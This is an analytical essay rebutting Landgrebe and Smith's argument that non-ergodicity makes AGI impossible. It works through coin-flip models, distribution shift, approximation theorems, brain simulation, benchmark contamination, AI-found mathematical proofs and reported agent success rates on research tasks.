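After two rounds, a player who staked 1 has 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 or 0.36, depending on how the coin lands. The average is 1.1025, a gain of 5 per cent per round, but three of the four equally likely outcomes lose money. One head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical player loses about 5 per cent per round.

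| Rounds | Average wealth | Typical (median) wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 131.5 | 0.005 |

To finish ahead after 100 rounds, a player needs at least 56 heads, which happens to about 14 per cent of players. Only about 1 per cent finish with more than the average, because a few very large fortunes raise it. A player who flipped 100 heads, for example, would have about 4 × 10^17 times the stake. Wealth in this game is non-ergodic: the average over all players grows without limit, but the wealth of almost every player who keeps going approaches zero.

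A program a few lines long models this process exactly. It starts with 1, then repeatedly picks heads or tails at random and multiplies by 1.5 for heads or 0.6 for tails. It can't predict a particular player's next flip, but it gives every possible history the right probability.

An observer could also learn the rule from one player. Dividing each round's wealth by the previous round's always gives either 1.5 or 0.6. After 1,000 rounds the observer would know both numbers and could estimate the chance of heads to within a few percentage points. The observer could then calculate the average over all players, even though the observed player would almost certainly be close to ruin. This works because the ratio between successive rounds is ergodic, although wealth is not. The game is therefore a counterexample to Landgrebe and Smith's general claim in 2021 that no laws can be deduced from observing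 the elements of a non-ergodic system, however long the observation lasts.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate part of this objection, replying that the simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack regularity, meaning recurrent patterns. They have a point, since nobody knows how to turn a friendship or an election into a series of independent coin flips. But their argument then depends on a lack of recurrent patterns instead of on non-ergodicity. Human life has many such patterns, and they themselves mention sleeping, feeding and most of the syntax of a language. Whether there are enough of them for a machine to converse or do a job depends on the conversations and jobs, and can't be settled by the definition of ergodicity.

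### Two different problems for a learner

Developers train a model by reducing its average error on a set of examples, hoping that its average error in use will be similar. Statistical theory supports this if the training examples and the cases it handles in use come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case is equally likely in both. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a non-ergodic process breaks this condition, so low error in training doesn't guarantee low error in use.

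A change in distribution can raise a model's error rate. Suppose a model gets 1 per cent of easy questions wrong and 20 per cent of hard ones. If 90 per cent of the training questions are easy, its average error is 2.9 per cent. If users ask easy and hard questions equally often, the error rises to 10.5 per cent, though the model hasn't changed. Somebody who knows the new mixture can calculate this in advance. A third kind of question that never came up in training is a more serious problem, because the training results contain no direct evidence about it. Landgrebe and Smith's formula for their condition describes this worse case, in which deployment includes something that training did not.

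A process can be non-ergodic even if its distribution never changes. Suppose a bag holds three coins that land heads 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the time, and someone draws one at random and flips only that coin. The process is non-ergodic because the long-run share of heads depends on which coin they drew. But the distribution of sequences stays the same, because every new sequence begins with a draw from the same bag.

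A learner can handle this very well. Before the first flip, it should give heads a probability of 50 per cent. After one head, the third coin becomes more likely, so the probability of heads on the next flip rises to 58 per cent. After eight heads in ten flips it is about 72 per cent, because the third coin is now much more likely than the others.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, trained transformers on sequences of this kind. The models' errors closely matched those of an ideal reasoner who knew what was in the bag. When the bag holds many coins, not knowing which one was drawn adds about 1/(2n) to the loss after n flips, so doubling the number of flips halves this extra loss. When the coin was fair, the predictions of both the models and the ideal reasoner got worse at first, because the first few flips made the coin look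 biased.

Riechers and colleagues point out that text from the internet is also non-ergodic. In a book about Harry Potter, "Mr." often comes before "Dursley", while in *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* it often comes before "Wonka", and reading one book never reveals the statistics of the other. A model that has learned from both can tell from a single name which kind of text it is processing. On their account, training on a non-ergodic source is one reason language models adapt to context. This counts against one part of Landgrebe and Smith's case, which treats non-ergodicity as fatal to learning.

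The result applies only to tests drawn from the same mixture as the training data. Suppose somebody changes the mixture by adding a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails. A learner that considers only the three original coins will settle on the fair one and predict 50 per cent forever, because it can't represent an alternating coin.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument requires an extreme form of this second problem, a changing distribution, in which new situations differ so much from old ones that nothing a machine has learned carries over. Non-ergodicity does not imply this, but the two are connected because humanity has only one history to learn from. If the world is like a ball that may one day roll into another valley, even a complete record of the past could be unrepresentative of the future.

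But people also have only one history to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. But an adult who handles a new situation well has had decades of practice with other situations, and has a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. If new situations had nothing in common with old ones, that preparation would be useless to people too. People's success with new situations shows that these usually share some structure with old ones, and the disagreement is about whether a machine can find that structure.

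### What a network can represent

One theoretical reply to Landgrebe and Smith uses the universal approximation theorem, which states that a network with a single layer of non-linear units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what an agent perceives to what it does, some network can approximate it to any desired accuracy.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem shows only that good weights exist, not that training will find them. They add that it covers fixed functions on bounded regions, whereas complex systems keep changing their range. They also doubt its assumption that there is a stable function to approximate.

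The first answer is right and is enough to defeat the reply. Ordinary polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, and nobody has taken this as evidence that polynomials will become intelligent. The theorem removes one possible obstacle, but we can only find out whether training succeeds by trying it.

The other two answers are weaker. An agent's senses are limited even if the world is open-ended. A camera with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness can produce only a finite number of pictures. A fixed function can also cope with changing circumstances if its input includes recent events. The learner with the three coins always uses the same rule to turn past flips into a forecast, but its forecasts differ from one coin to another. Much of what a person does in an unfamiliar town may likewise come from stable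 ways of finding things out.

### Simulating the physics of a brain

A second reply starts from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, a claim now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Deutsch showed that ordinary Turing machines don't satisfy it in the strict sense intended, and described a universal quantum computer that would. The argument for AGI then runs as follows:

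1. A human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Its state changes according to the laws of physics. In quantum mechanics, the state of an isolated system after a time t is its starting state multiplied by e^(−iHt/ħ), where H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy and ħ is a constant of nature.
3. By the principle, a universal quantum computer can therefore simulate a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They add that a simulation would need the Hamiltonian and starting state of roughly 10^26 particles and of the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy and information. Nobody has these or could measure them. Writing down the general quantum state of just 300 two-state particles takes 2^300 numbers, or about 10^90, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Landgrebe and Smith are right that no engineer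 will build a mind this way.

Landgrebe and Smith's third objection fails. They say that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one trajectory of a non-ergodic system, not predict an open environment. But a living brain also follows one trajectory and can't predict an open environment, and they count it as intelligent. A simulated brain that received the same signals and gave the same responses would do whatever the original does.

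Landgrebe and Smith make their main concession in the second objection. They deny only that anybody can obtain a full description of a brain, not that a computer could run one, and at the end of the paper they call this an "in-practice unobtainability". That is much weaker than the abstract's claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. No theorem establishes which models people will be able to obtain. Trained networks are also models, and developers obtain them without knowing the brain's Hamiltonian, so the practical question is how good such models can become.

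### Contaminated tests

Supporters of AGI often answer this question with test scores. Landgrebe and Smith object that many of these scores are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problems from public software projects. A model has to fix each problem, and the project's own tests check the result. The best reported scores were near 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had validated.

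According to Landgrebe and Smith, OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting this score. Its staff had found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests the solutions were in the training data. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes private code, leading models scored about 23 per cent when it came out. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination accounts for only part of the difference.

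OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some of the tests rejected solutions that worked. This counts against Landgrebe and Smith, because such tests make a model look worse than it is.

The problem goes beyond programming. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked models to fill it in. Some commercial models could, which is hard to explain unless they had already seen the questions. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects every kind of contamination. Selective reporting can also inflate scores. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from unnamed models, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. If ten equally good versions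 each had a random error of about 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 15 points too high.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence but are not evidence that it is impossible. They propose a better test, using data that developers keep out of training, renew continually and protect from optimisation. They predict that machines will fail this test on token sequences that are absent from their training material.

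Machines already pass that test if it is taken literally. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 possible sequences of 20 tokens, so almost any long message from a user is absent from the training text. Landgrebe and Smith must mean new kinds of problem. They say that a 2025 study of reasoning models, *The Illusion of Thinking*, already makes the failure obvious. In that study, models solved small versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi but broke down on larger ones. However, the Tower of Hanoi has a well-known solution, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so adding disks makes the solution longer without making the problem new. With 15 disks it takes 32,767 moves, and a person who wrote them all out would probably also make mistakes.

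### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics are a better test of this kind, because no training text can contain a solution that nobody has found. On 6 October 2026, three days before the date on Landgrebe and Smith's paper, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took about three hours of computing on average. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts. The model therefore made progress on roughly one in eleven of these problems, which mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

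One of the results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed. Imagine a network of people who must each choose one of k colours. Every link between two people has a rule that pairs off the colours, so that one person's choice determines the other's. If all the rules can be satisfied, it is easy to find a solution by trying each colour for the first person and following the links. The conjecture concerns networks in which some rules must fail. It is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish a network where 99 per cent of the rules can be satisfied from one where at most 1 per cent can. This means that a fast method for doing so would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

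Mowshowitz quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She would very probably have known of any published proof, so the model is unlikely to have repeated one from its training material. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's Claude models. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes how others soon checked the proof by computer and shortened it to as few as 76,000 lines of code.

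Contamination can also come, more subtly, from unpublished work. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic suggested OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier-Stokes equations may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. Even if he were right, it would be hard to explain hundreds of results in different fields this way.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply more strongly that mathematics is very different from a playground. Its axioms don't change and a valid proof step stays valid, so even problems that are new to a machine follow the same rules. The proofs therefore refute the prediction that machines can't cope with sequences absent from their training material, but they don't show that machines can cope when the rules themselves change.

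### Conversation and traffic

Conversation is closer to what Landgrebe and Smith have in mind, because the other speaker is a complex system by their definition. In 2021 they predicted that a machine trained on recorded conversations would soon fail in a way that people don't. They were partly right, since language models still make mistakes that no person would. But Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

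Persuading someone to give money is a good test because the machine has to respond to objections from a person whose replies it can't know in advance. The machine succeeded without an exact model of that person, as salespeople do. The result does not show that a machine can keep up a friendship for years, where shared history matters more and success is harder to define.

In their 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith discussed a self-driving car in the dense traffic of downtown San Francisco, where they thought engineers could not collect adequate examples. Waymo opened its driverless taxis in the city to the general public in 2024. The cars meet situations that their engineers never recorded, and sometimes they stop and get in the way. Waymo also prepares detailed maps, adds new data as it goes, and has staff who can advise a stuck car. The taxis show that engineers can make a machine good enough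 for a job among complex systems without a complete sample of the situations it will meet, though not that a machine can drive anywhere under any conditions.

Landgrebe and Smith also claim in the 2026 paper that machines can't acquire practical intelligence, or know-how, because no suitable training data could ever exist. Drivers can't fully explain how they judge a gap in traffic, but a car's cameras can record the gap and what happened next. The claim may be more plausible for skills that leave less of a record, such as comforting a frightened child.

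### Checkable and open-ended work

Research on new AI systems combines several of these difficulties. The tasks keep changing, many involve a company's unpublished code, and nobody has written down the answers beforehand. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents complete such tasks without help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
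| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers decide which tasks to give the agents, so this is not a controlled test. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the gain may come from changes in what researchers delegate. But these tasks are closer to Landgrebe and Smith's renewable test than a fixed set of questions would be, and the agents do much better than the paper's prediction would suggest.

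Agents are also far from reliable. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that standard tests overstate their abilities because they include only tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. By Naam's calculation from the companies' own figures, agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on test scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because the tests measure how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster.

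Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Probability explains some of the gap. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 per cent, and a proof checker will identify any correct proof. If each of 100 proposed research directions has the same 5 per cent chance of being good, but nobody can tell which ones are, picking one at random succeeds only 5 per cent of the time. Developers can also reward correct proofs during training, while for open-ended work they have only slower and less reliable signals.

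Physics illustrates the difficulty. According to Defector, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens trying to construct a realistic quantum theory of gravity and did not succeed. Many theories may be consistent, and only experiments can show which is true.

The gap would support Landgrebe and Smith if novelty caused it. One way to test this is to compare very new tasks that have checkable answers with familiar open-ended tasks. The open problems in mathematics were new, and the machines solved hundreds of them. By contrast, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists experiment planning, software quality and research judgment among the agents' weaknesses, although thousands of books and papers discuss how to plan an experiment. This suggests that machines lack good feedback more than they lack similar examples. If so,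 progress on open-ended work may be slow and expensive, but it doesn't face a barrier of the kind Landgrebe and Smith describe.

Between August and October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 69 per cent of communication tasks, 58 per cent of analytical ones and 43 per cent of those that involved building research infrastructure. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Verifiability does not fully explain these differences either, because code is usually easier to test than a written summary. How much error a job tolerates probably matters too, since a summary with a small flaw can still be useful, while a small flaw in a large program can stop it from working.

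The evidence about original ideas is changing quickly. Infobae reports that the researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, credited people with all of its central ideas. Among those who did the same work on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with key insights. Another had come up with the main idea alone but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers responsible for later stages of training and for safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.
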